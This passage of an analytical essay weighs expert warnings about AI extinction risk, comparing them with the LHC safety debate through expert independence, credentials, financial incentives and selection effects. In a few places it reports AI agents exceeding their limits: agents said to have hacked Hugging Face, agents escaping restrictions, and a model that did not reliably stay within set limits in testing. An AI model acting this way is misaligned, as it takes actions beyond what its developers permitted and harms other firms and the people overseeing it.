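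The physicists who declared the LHC safe were partly in this position. Many of them relied on the argument from natural collisions, and a flaw in it would have misled them all. But real experts do misapply their methods, so the outside scientists who checked CERN's reasoning still added some evidence. Barnett also gives an example of such checking, in which a student copies a classmate's answer but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. He always agrees with a right answer and agrees with a wrong one half the time, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2.

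Hinton and Bengio are more like this student than like the guru's followers. Most AI researchers had dismissed the outsiders' arguments, and few people in 2014 could have predicted that these two would adopt them. Their alarm therefore adds some evidence beyond the outsiders' own alarm. When someone joins an AI company because its founders already fear AI, that person's alarm is easier to predict and is weaker evidence.

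Language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question about the risk from AI. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. He warns that the answers are not independent, since the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A listener who already knows the polls therefore learns almost nothing about the danger from the 241 answers.

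### What philosophers dispute about counting

Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that Goldman's proof that an expert's followers add no evidence depends on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with weather forecasts. People who repeat whatever a certain meteorologist says may know nothing about the weather but be good at choosing meteorologists. If so, their choice of her is evidence that she is reliable.

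This is true, but Barnett has a good answer to a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. The listener benefits from learning that the follower checked the expert's reliability and was satisfied. Once she knows that, she learns nothing more when he repeats a particular forecast, and she would be just as well informed if illness had kept him from repeating it. In the collider case, the American and German committees that relied on CERN's review were vouching for the reviewers. Their support has some value, but much less than two further investigations would have had.

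A more independent group is also not always more reliable. Another philosopher, Finnur Dellsén, offered a proof that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found that the proof works only because Dellsén assumed that close-knit and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Close-knit groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement is about falsehoods. If both groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a falsehood, agreement among the close-knit experts is better evidence. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

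Wright still values independence, because he thinks a group makes fewer mistakes when its members can criticise a claim from many directions. That requires people who know different things as well as people who think for themselves. Francesco Calogero thought for himself when he criticised the RHIC safety studies, but he shared their assumption that space has only three dimensions.

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a listener would need to know a great deal about a field to judge whether its experts rely on one another too much. Scientists cannot work without such reliance. Some papers have hundreds of authors, few of whom could repeat the others' part of the work, and a biologist may accept much of evolutionary theory on trust. How much reliance is too much varies from field to field, and usually only people in the field can tell. People who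 deny climate change exploit this by calling the scientific consensus groupthink. A sceptic who says that AI researchers merely echo one another may be right, but most listeners are no better able to check that claim than the researchers' own claims.

### Should credentials count at all?

Rothman would rather listeners judged the arguments than the people making them. In his Scientific American essay, he calls the online debate over his and Grigory Vilkovisky's credentials "noise". He had written that if Vilkovisky was right, black holes made at CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously". He meant as physics, but readers thought he meant as a threat to the Earth. For Rothman, the only issue was whether Vilkovisky was right, regardless of whether he belonged to the Russian Academy of Sciences.

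An expert's credentials are useful as evidence that their argument is probably sound, but a listener who has checked the argument no longer needs that evidence. Once Hermann Nicolai had found the error in Otto Rössler's paper, anyone who could follow the correction could disregard Rössler's professorship. Adrian Kent's criticism of the RHIC studies depends even less on his credentials, because readers can do the multiplication themselves.

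Unlike Kent's, most technical arguments depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can judge. He suggests that a novice can still learn from watching a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who does not. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater can answer every objection without being right, and will often look better than a real expert. In the exchange over Plaga's black hole, Giddings and Mangano never answered his second argument. A novice using Goldman's test might have sided with Plaga on that argument, although the physicists who knew the subject best rejected his conclusion.

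Rothman concedes that even scientists cannot reach informed conclusions outside their own expertise, and that "we cannot expect more of journalists or the citizenry". For journalists and citizens, then, credentials are weak evidence, but often the best they have. A listener who cannot follow general relativity is right to believe Nicolai over Rössler because gravity is Nicolai's subject, even though that reason would be worthless in a physics seminar.

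Some philosophers think even this asks too much of the public or trusts experts too much. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. If that holds for AI, the likelihood ratio is close to one for both an expert's alarm and an expert's reassurance, so LeCun's lack of concern should move a listener no more than Hinton's fear. Mizrahi's evidence is less of a problem for the collider physicists, who could point to natural collisions instead of relying on judgment alone.

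A novice has the least need to settle these disputes when nearly all the experts agree. Goldman accepts that a novice may be right to side with the majority if it includes almost every expert and she has reason to think that they did not merely copy one another. When opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller group may be more reliable or more independent than a larger one, and she often has no good way to find out. Someone who knew no physics could therefore reasonably trust the physicists about the LHC, but AI researchers are more divided, so someone who knows no computer science cannot settle the question about AI by counting the worried researchers.

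Rothman suggests an international body that would appoint disinterested panels to hear disputes about dangerous science. Such a panel could examine arguments that the public cannot follow, but the public would still have to trust its members on the basis of who they are.

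## Do money and career push experts towards alarm or towards reassurance?

A listener who cannot follow an expert's argument can still ask what the expert stands to gain. Critics have asked this about the physicists who called colliders safe and about the AI researchers who call their own work dangerous. They accuse the physicists of playing down a danger to keep their collider, and AI companies of exaggerating one to sell their products.

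### Physicists with a machine to run

Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, made the fullest argument that the physicists' interests had compromised them. He thought the odds of the LHC causing a disaster were "quite slim", but he did not trust the official assurances, because nearly everyone competent to give them wanted the machine to run. The LHC had become almost all of CERN's work, and CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research.

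He asked readers to imagine a drug company that brought a medicine to market because five employees said it was safe, relying on a study by another employee and a scientist about to start a visiting post there. It would be a huge scandal, he wrote, yet CERN had cleared the LHC in much the same way. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because one of CERN's five reviewers worked in Moscow.) He found similar ties behind the RHIC studies. By his account, three of the four physicists on Brookhaven's committee were planning experiments at RHIC. The other study came from theorists at CERN, whose own next collider raised the same fear about strangelets.

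Johnson also explained why a physicist with private doubts might keep quiet. Someone who objected might be refused tenure, struggle to publish and lose friends in the field. Even without those penalties, the choices looked bad:

| The physicist's choice | If the LHC is harmless | If the LHC is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, but the LHC runs anyway | Becomes a laughing stock | Is right, but has little time to enjoy it |
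| Objects and stops the LHC | Takes the blame for ruining the field's best opportunity | Takes the same blame, and can never prove the danger was real |
| Supports the LHC or stays silent | Shares in a triumph | Suffers a brief embarrassment |

A physicist gets a good outcome only by going along with a machine that turns out to be harmless. If many physicists reasoned this way, few would have objected even if the LHC had been dangerous, so their near-unanimity is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

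In the table, the end of the world counts as an embarrassment. Defenders of the LHC disagreed, asking why physicists, who love their children as much as anyone, would support a machine that might kill them. Johnson replied that he suspected physicists of accepting a small risk that other people would refuse, though nobody suspected them of accepting a likely disaster. His evidence was the Brookhaven committee's remark about a "comfortable margin of error". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) compares the limit behind that remark, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, with a standard that American regulators often apply to private companies, stepping in when a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The committee had other reasons to think the true risk was far below its upper limit, but it is hard to imagine a regulator calling such a limit comfortable.

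Johnson also suspected social pressure. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word *groupthink* for when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives. During a talk at CERN, John Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Johnson took the joke as a sign that dissent was unwelcome. One joke is weak evidence, and he admitted that finding out how much physicists were censoring themselves would require sworn testimony.

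The best defence of the physicists is Tony Rothman's, that only data, principles and mathematics count. CERN's reviewers published their arguments, so anyone with the training could look for mistakes, and a physicist's ambitions don't affect whether a white dwarf survives. Adrian Kent examined the RHIC studies, and both contained errors that made the risk sound smaller than their own limits allowed, as Johnson would have expected. But the errors concerned what a given limit meant and whether it was good enough, not how strangelets behave. The physicists' interests had much more room to influence what they called comfortable than what they calculated. Johnson made a similar point about Giddings and Mangano, who concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no significant risk. He thought that "significant" was an ethical judgment, and that someone with no stake in the machine might make it differently.

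Several people proposed ways to get judgments of that kind from someone else:

- Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposed an experiment, and experts with no stake to join the debate well before it ran.
- Francesco Calogero suggested two teams, a blue one that would be as objective as possible and a red one that would try to prove the experiment dangerous.
- Richard Posner, as the Environmental Law Institute recounts, proposed a permanent body of experts to inform the public.
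- Johnson preferred ordinary judges. A judge who could not follow the physics could still ask whether the theory kept changing, whether the work was careless, whether the group was credulous and whether its members were biased.

All these proposals are limited by how few people both understand the physics and have no stake in the outcome. A panel of disinterested experts would be hard to fill when so many particle physicists depended on the LHC, and judges, who have no stake, can't check a calculation. Calogero's red team avoids the problem best because it doesn't need disinterested people and instead gives some of the experts a reason to find the danger.

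### Alarm as a sales pitch

Johnson's argument implies that alarm from an AI insider is more convincing, because insiders also have a project to protect. Critics of the AI industry reject this reasoning because they think fear of the product is good for business.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that a product will take over the world has accepted its makers' claims about how powerful it is, and spreads them. Even honest critics who have nothing to sell and take no money can promote a company this way if they don't check its claims. A podcast from Vice applied the idea to talk of AI doom.

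In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied the concept to Anthropic after Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger backed him up. Seymour does not doubt that both men believe what they say. He thinks the belief is useful to the company because it gives a reason to keep building, since worse people will make the technology if conscientious people do not. A machine that could destroy everyone also sounds worth enormous investment. He adds a technical objection, that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. This is less reassuring than he intends, because people who fear AI are worried about what a system does, and a thermostat heats the house without having an inner life.

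In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) also thinks that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch suggested that companies may be showing off unintentionally when they disclose that their agents have escaped their limits.

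In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. He rightly finds this absurd. Ford's warning would not sell trucks, because nobody wants a truck that catches fire. A warning about AI can attract buyers only because they want the power that makes it frightening, and the hype argument depends on this difference.

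The timing of Coxon's post made people more suspicious. It appeared on 8 September 2026, when investors were already expecting Anthropic to sell shares to the public. The company filed its papers on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Investors pushed the price 17% above what Anthropic had charged on the first day, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* calls the sale the biggest public offering in history and puts the company's value at $2 trillion.

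Some analysts had immediately seen an advantage in the warnings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". He said the danger could bring in revenue because, if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments must buy it to defend themselves.

Others told Peck that the subject hardly mattered. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the end of civilisation does not usually come up in his meetings. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some feared the talk would backfire and lead the White House to take a share of the company. If most investors ignore talk of extinction, it neither attracts much investment nor drives much away.

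Anthropic's share price can't settle the matter either. The Business Times points out that buying the shares makes sense whether or not the fears are justified, because investors will profit if AI turns out to be safe and their losses won't matter if it kills them. Carpenter (2026), in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity*, counts nearly a hundred pages of risks in the company's prospectus, but these don't help much, because companies that sell shares have to disclose risks and lawyers write such sections to prevent lawsuits.

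Serazio's own research offers some evidence against the hype argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes invite people to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. When AI companies advertise to the public, they apparently choose to promote convenience rather than talk about extinction. A defender of the argument could answer that the talk of extinction is aimed at investors instead, but investors told Peck they were not thinking about it, and that matters more if they are the intended audience.

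### Alarm as a way to get favourable rules

Marc Andreessen, the investor whose account of moral panics Andrew Ng endorsed, has a different commercial explanation. He says the companies are trying to get governments to regulate AI in a way that keeps competitors out, rather than trying to impress customers.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applies to AI a pattern that economists have observed in reform movements and illustrate with the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. "Bootleggers" grew rich selling illegal liquor while the ban lasted. In AI, he writes, the Baptists are true believers ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that new companies cannot afford to follow. He argues that the bootleggers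 usually win, and his example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted it to break up the biggest banks, but it left those banks larger.

He offers three more explanations for the believers themselves. Some researchers exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem more important, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer did when he lamented his part in the atomic bomb. Others earn a living as experts on AI risk, and the rest, he suggests, belong to something like a cult.

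The bootlegger argument is about who would gain from regulation, not whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen accepts this, writing that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right, and that impugning people's motives is not enough. But he is careless about whom he accuses. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed a link that Andreessen gives as an example of people paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had found benefits in AI as well as dangers.

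Andreessen also has a financial stake. His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups and says that it built a policy and political programme to stand up for "builders and innovators" against rules of this kind. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the bootlegger comparison on a podcast that the firm sponsors. His investments are as good a reason to discount his reassurance as a salary for worrying about AI is to discount someone's warnings.

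Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, assumes by contrast that regulation hurts AI companies. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians respond to warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure".

The first political reactions to Coxon fit this view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the laboratories as being "in full panic" about public opinion even before he posted. Within two days Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had loudly championed beating China in AI, said the technology needed guardrails. Big Technology was less accurate in expecting the episode to reduce enthusiasm for the share offerings, since Anthropic's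 does not seem to have suffered.

Andreessen sees regulation as a reward for AI companies, while Big Technology sees it as a punishment. Both can be right about different rules. Rules that are expensive to follow favour the biggest companies, as Alex Kantrowitz, who runs Big Technology, has himself argued. But a pause stops the leaders along with everyone else, and it most hurts the company that has spent the most. Andreessen's theory therefore implies that AI companies will support paperwork requirements and resist anything that might stop them.

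The companies' lobbying only partly fits either account. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Leaders or laboratory heads at OpenAI and Google had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If those companies had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they could have started by supporting this bill. But on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. That is easier to reconcile with Andreessen's theory, although a company whose agents had recently hacked another firm might have expected rules anyway and wanted a say in them.

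In 2024, companies whose executives had asked the world to treat AI like nuclear war fought one of the first serious attempts to regulate it. A person can fear extinction and still oppose a particular bill as badly written, but the companies' opposition also gives listeners a reason to discount the executives' warnings.

### Do the companies behave as if alarm pays?

Most people who sell AI have discouraged the fear that it will cause extinction, which one would not expect if that fear helped sell it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of machines with general intelligence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Few people would have gained more from a belief that AI was all-powerful than Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sold most of the chips that AI runs on, but he told the *New Yorker*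 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work".

Reassurance can also serve a company's interests. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Johnson suspected the physicists of the same motive. The meeting suggests that large technology companies have usually seen fear of AI as a threat to their business. The hype argument may still apply to a few specialised laboratories, whose value depends on what their systems might do one day. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies whose leaders have warned most.

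Even there, the warnings did not simply grow as the companies had more to sell. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, he told a conference that year that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In early 2023 he still described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That November, when ChatGPT was a year old and selling well, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct. His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction.

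The warnings came before the products, which rules out the simplest version of the hype argument, but they did not come before the fund-raising. Seymour's article in Jacobin notes that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI, as a rival to Google's DeepMind, and that Musk used to tell people that AI could make humanity extinct while climate change could not. A cynic could say Altman used fear to attract money and staff when he had no product, and reassurance once he had one. His record fits that reading as well as it fits a sincere change of mind. This is a reason to give Altman's statements little weight in either direction, but it isn't evidence about anyone else.

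A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its leaders' statements. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it in internal tests. If OpenAI had only wanted to look dangerous, it would have released the model.

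These decisions cost OpenAI money, but they came after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and any company whose product breaks into another firm has legal and commercial reasons to stop. They show that OpenAI had trouble controlling its systems and took the trouble seriously, but not that its leaders expect extinction. Sean O'Kane, another of the TechCrunch editors in 凤凰网科技's report, also thought the incidents looked more like the work of companies that did not fully understand how their models behave than like polished publicity.

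Andreessen advises watching what the companies do, and mostly they keep building. Their usual defence is that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said he was glad Anthropic at least warned of the danger, but he was not convinced by its reason for carrying on. The defence could be correct, but it is also very convenient for the people who make it, because it would mean that the work making them rich is also the responsible thing to do.

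### Employees, leavers and academics

Most of this concerns executives, whose motives are the hardest to work out. Other people who warn about AI have different things to gain and lose.

| Who | What alarm could bring them | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Investors, recruits, influence over new rules | Pauses, regulation, public hostility |
| Employees | A higher share price, if alarm sells | Their jobs, or the value of their shares if governments slow the work |
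| Former employees | Interviews, book deals, work for campaign groups | Salaries and shares that have not yet vested |
| Academics | Grants and attention | The respect of sceptical colleagues |

A *statement against interest* is a claim that the speaker loses something by making, and people often give it more weight for that reason. Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent case. He gave up shares that would have become his in early November, shortly before Anthropic went public. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch thought Hubinger's figure of over 10% was subjective and impossible to check, but he still distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk, because Coxon had sacrificed his career for his opinion.

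Big Technology gives less weight to the sacrifice. It points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers from lobby groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning. Nobody can tell yet whether Coxon will end up richer or poorer. But he gave up something definite for rewards he could not count on, since most people who resign in protest do not get the 150 million views he got.

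The collider critics faced the same accusation. According to Johnson, Ellis called them "nuts" and suggested they were doing it for money. Whatever Walter Wagner's motives were, the physicists had far better grounds than those for rejecting his claims.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is useful evidence about employees who stayed. Nearly a quarter of its signatories at launch were anonymous. They gave up any personal publicity that could have led to a book deal or a podcast invitation, presumably because they thought their names could get them into trouble.

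Hubinger, by contrast, put his name to a high chance of extinction and kept his job, and Seymour calls his statement "officially sanctioned, even approved". A physicist at CERN who had announced a 10% chance that the LHC would kill everyone would probably have fared much worse. Hubinger's alarm did him little harm at Anthropic, where the chief executive himself gives odds of disaster, so it does not deserve the extra weight of a statement against interest. It may still deserve weight because of what he knows.

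Academics have the least to sell. Yoshua Bengio built his career at a university and never moved to a big technology company. Hinton worked at Google until he left to speak freely. He was near the end of his career, so he gave up less than a younger man would have, but he has not promoted anyone's product since. He told Channel 4 News that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and he wants governments and companies to slow the work down. Neither the hype argument nor the bootlegger argument explains his warnings well.

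Vanity might push experts towards alarm. Hinton helped to invent the technology, so his life's work is more important if it is powerful enough to end the world. This is Andreessen's von Neumann explanation, and it is impossible to disprove for any one person. Yet Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, would gain as much importance from a dangerous AI as they would, and he is not worried. The physicists who predicted black holes at the LHC could also have claimed that they had discovered the end of the world, but none of them did.

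LeCun has a financial interest too, because he now runs a company developing an alternative to language models and would benefit if investors believed that language models were a dead end. His own belief that they are a dead end is the first of his two technical reasons for not fearing extinction. He held that belief before he founded the company, so the company probably did not cause it, just as Anthropic's share offering did not cause its founders' fears.

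An insider's alarm is therefore most informative when their organization does not welcome it. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Ten years later his company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier".

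## Does it matter who chooses to work on AI and who gets heard?

Even if everyone who warns about AI is honest and has nothing to gain, their warnings could mislead the public, because the people who give them are not a random sample. Researchers choose whether to work on AI and whether to leave, and journalists choose whom to quote. Each choice can create a selection effect that makes alarm look more or less common than it is among people who understand the technology.

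### People who were worried when they arrived

Shane Legg, a New Zealander with a doctorate from a Swiss AI institute, co-founded the London lab DeepMind in 2010. A year later he told the website LessWrong that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. When Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million, it agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI. Legg was an insider, but he gave his warning before anyone had built the kind of machine he feared.

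Legg told TIME that he would often bring up the risks of human-level AI with people to "see how they react to it". Many found such talk "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that someone could be comfortable with it. If he hired for this quality, DeepMind's staff took the danger more seriously than most researchers from the start.

Sam Altman helped launch OpenAI in December 2015, ten months after he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The founders wrote in their launch announcement that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Within a week, Alexander (2015) discussed the company in *Should AI Be Open?* alongside the atomic bombs that H. G. Wells had imagined in 1914.

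Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Jacob Coxon described a belief there that Anthropic must build AI because nobody else will act responsibly. The software blogger paddo (2026) calls this the company's founding argument in *I Agree With Jacob*. The argument makes sense only to someone who already thinks AI is dangerous.

Effective altruists helped to pay for this. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported AI Impacts, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic. The movement also supports individuals. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on a conservative website, claims that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a "long-term future" programme run by another of Moskovitz's foundations. Townhall uses the claim to question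 his motives, but it is weak evidence for that, and paddo finds the funding allegations thin. The date is more interesting because, if the claim is true, Coxon had contact with a movement that fears AI before he began his three years of work at AI companies.

A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 5% of qualified graduates fear AI, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a laboratory that promises to prevent a catastrophe. The share of new staff who are worried is then:

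(5 × 5) / (5 × 5 + 95 × 1) = 25/120 ≈ 21%

A fifth of them would be worried on their first day, before learning anything from the inside. Samuel Marks has remarked that Anthropic's more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could mean that people become worried as they learn more, or that the earliest recruits were the most worried when they joined.

Fear can also keep people out of the field. In about 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach the "Singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, as fast as possible. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Yudkowsky then tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI, never found an answer that satisfied him, and now wants development to stop. Coxon left the industry. Nobody knows how many students never apply to AI companies because they think the work is too dangerous, so it is impossible to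 say which effect is stronger across the field.

People who thought a collider might destroy the Earth probably stayed out of particle physics, since they would hardly spend years training to run one. A worried student couldn't justify joining CERN on the grounds that a more reckless laboratory would otherwise make the first black hole, but people worried about AI can give that kind of reason for joining an AI laboratory. This explains some of the difference between the two fields, but not all of it, because Katja Grace's surveys also found many worried researchers, and the surveys probably under-represent the leading companies.

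### Who resigns, and who stays

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a warning in February 2026, and Coxon followed in September. People who leave for better pay rarely post that their old laboratory is safe, and people who are content to stay have nothing to announce. The public therefore hears mostly from people who are alarmed. Five such resignations from a laboratory of 1,000 people would look the same whether 50 or 950 of the remaining staff agreed with those who left.

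Resignations also change the mix of opinion inside a laboratory. If 300 of its 1,000 employees are alarmed and half of those 300 leave, the alarmed share falls from 30% to about 18% (150 of 850), although nobody has changed their mind. A laboratory that has lost its most worried safety researchers can truthfully report that its safety team is confident, so the team's reassurances are weaker evidence after the departures.

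Few people seem to have left Anthropic over the danger. The *Wall Street Journal* described Coxon as one of the first, while several people had left OpenAI and other companies for this reason, according to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24. Some worried employees move to another AI company. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and so did Coxon, who was drawn partly by Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If enough people make this move, OpenAI's staff will become less worried on average and Anthropic's more worried. That could help explain why Coxon found that the stakes were well understood at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

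Coxon's resignation is unusually good evidence about the people who remain, because some of them answered him. Evan Hubinger wrote that he was correct. Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote that the laboratories should slow down. Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." These replies show that some people who stay at Anthropic are afraid too. But the people who replied also selected themselves. An employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to argue with him in front of so large an audience, so the replies can't show how common the fear is.

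Coxon and Hubinger both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about what to do, and only Coxon left. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that the pressure to move fast would lead people to cut corners. He did not tell his former colleagues to quit. In the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed his posts in translation, he asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions. Someone who stays may be content, or may be as worried as Coxon and hope to do more good from inside.

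### Whom the public hears

By 13 September Coxon's announcement had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. All three gave much the same warning. Paddo thinks Coxon's spread because people still employed at the laboratories confirmed it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks it spread because people were finally scared enough to believe it. Both explanations are plausible, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Under either explanation, Coxon had no better evidence of extinction than Leike or Sharma, so the size of his audience is no reason to give his warning more weight than theirs.

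Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants reporters to draw on many kinds of expertise. Philip Ball, who quotes her in his essay for Prospect, describes journalists who uncritically believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, but ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". A *Newsnight* presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

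Her complaint is older than the Coxon affair. Other researchers told VentureBeat in 2023 that talk of extinction was drowning out people who drew attention to current harms. In a post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender also objected to journalists who described a "schism" between people who fear rogue machines and people who study present harms, a framing she called ahistorical.

Bender is right that reporters gave a 27-year-old who trained language models far more attention than they gave most people who have studied the technology's effects for years. Reporters can also make an alarmed expert sound more dramatic. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Yoshua Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he never said this. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for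 people inside the field.

News coverage can explain why the public thinks experts are afraid, but not why Hinton or Hubinger is afraid. Reporters also quote sceptics who are famous enough, such as Yann LeCun. The people they overlook are less famous, and include both critics of the industry and ordinary researchers.

Chris Manning, the Stanford computer scientist whom Andrew Ng cited in *Existential Risk?*, made a similar point when he contrasted a large, quiet majority of researchers with the "loud AI Safety crowd". He is surely right that most researchers are quiet, and anyone who judges the field from headlines will think researchers are more frightened than they are.

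It is harder to know what the quiet researchers think. Surveys reach some of them, but most people ignore the invitations. About half of those who answered Grace's latest survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, though someone can give that answer and still believe, like Manning's majority, that people can reduce the risk. People can also be afraid and say nothing, as Coxon said of executives, and 267 of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names.

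### Two researchers who changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio came to fear that AI could cause human extinction only after decades of working on it, and fear of AI was not why they entered the field. Bengio began his research in 1986, and Hinton started earlier.

Hinton already had other worries. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that he told Nick Bostrom in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, though he thought it would arrive "no sooner than 2070". Asked why he carried on, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He later told The Spectator Australia that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked when PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, could explain why a joke was funny.

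When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age, he said he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. He now saw an advantage in how they share what they learn. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data, then share the results by copying the strengths of their connections. People have to explain things to each other, and Bengio puts human speech at about 39 bits a second. Later that year, Hinton told WNYC Studios that he was "a latecomer to worrying about the risks".

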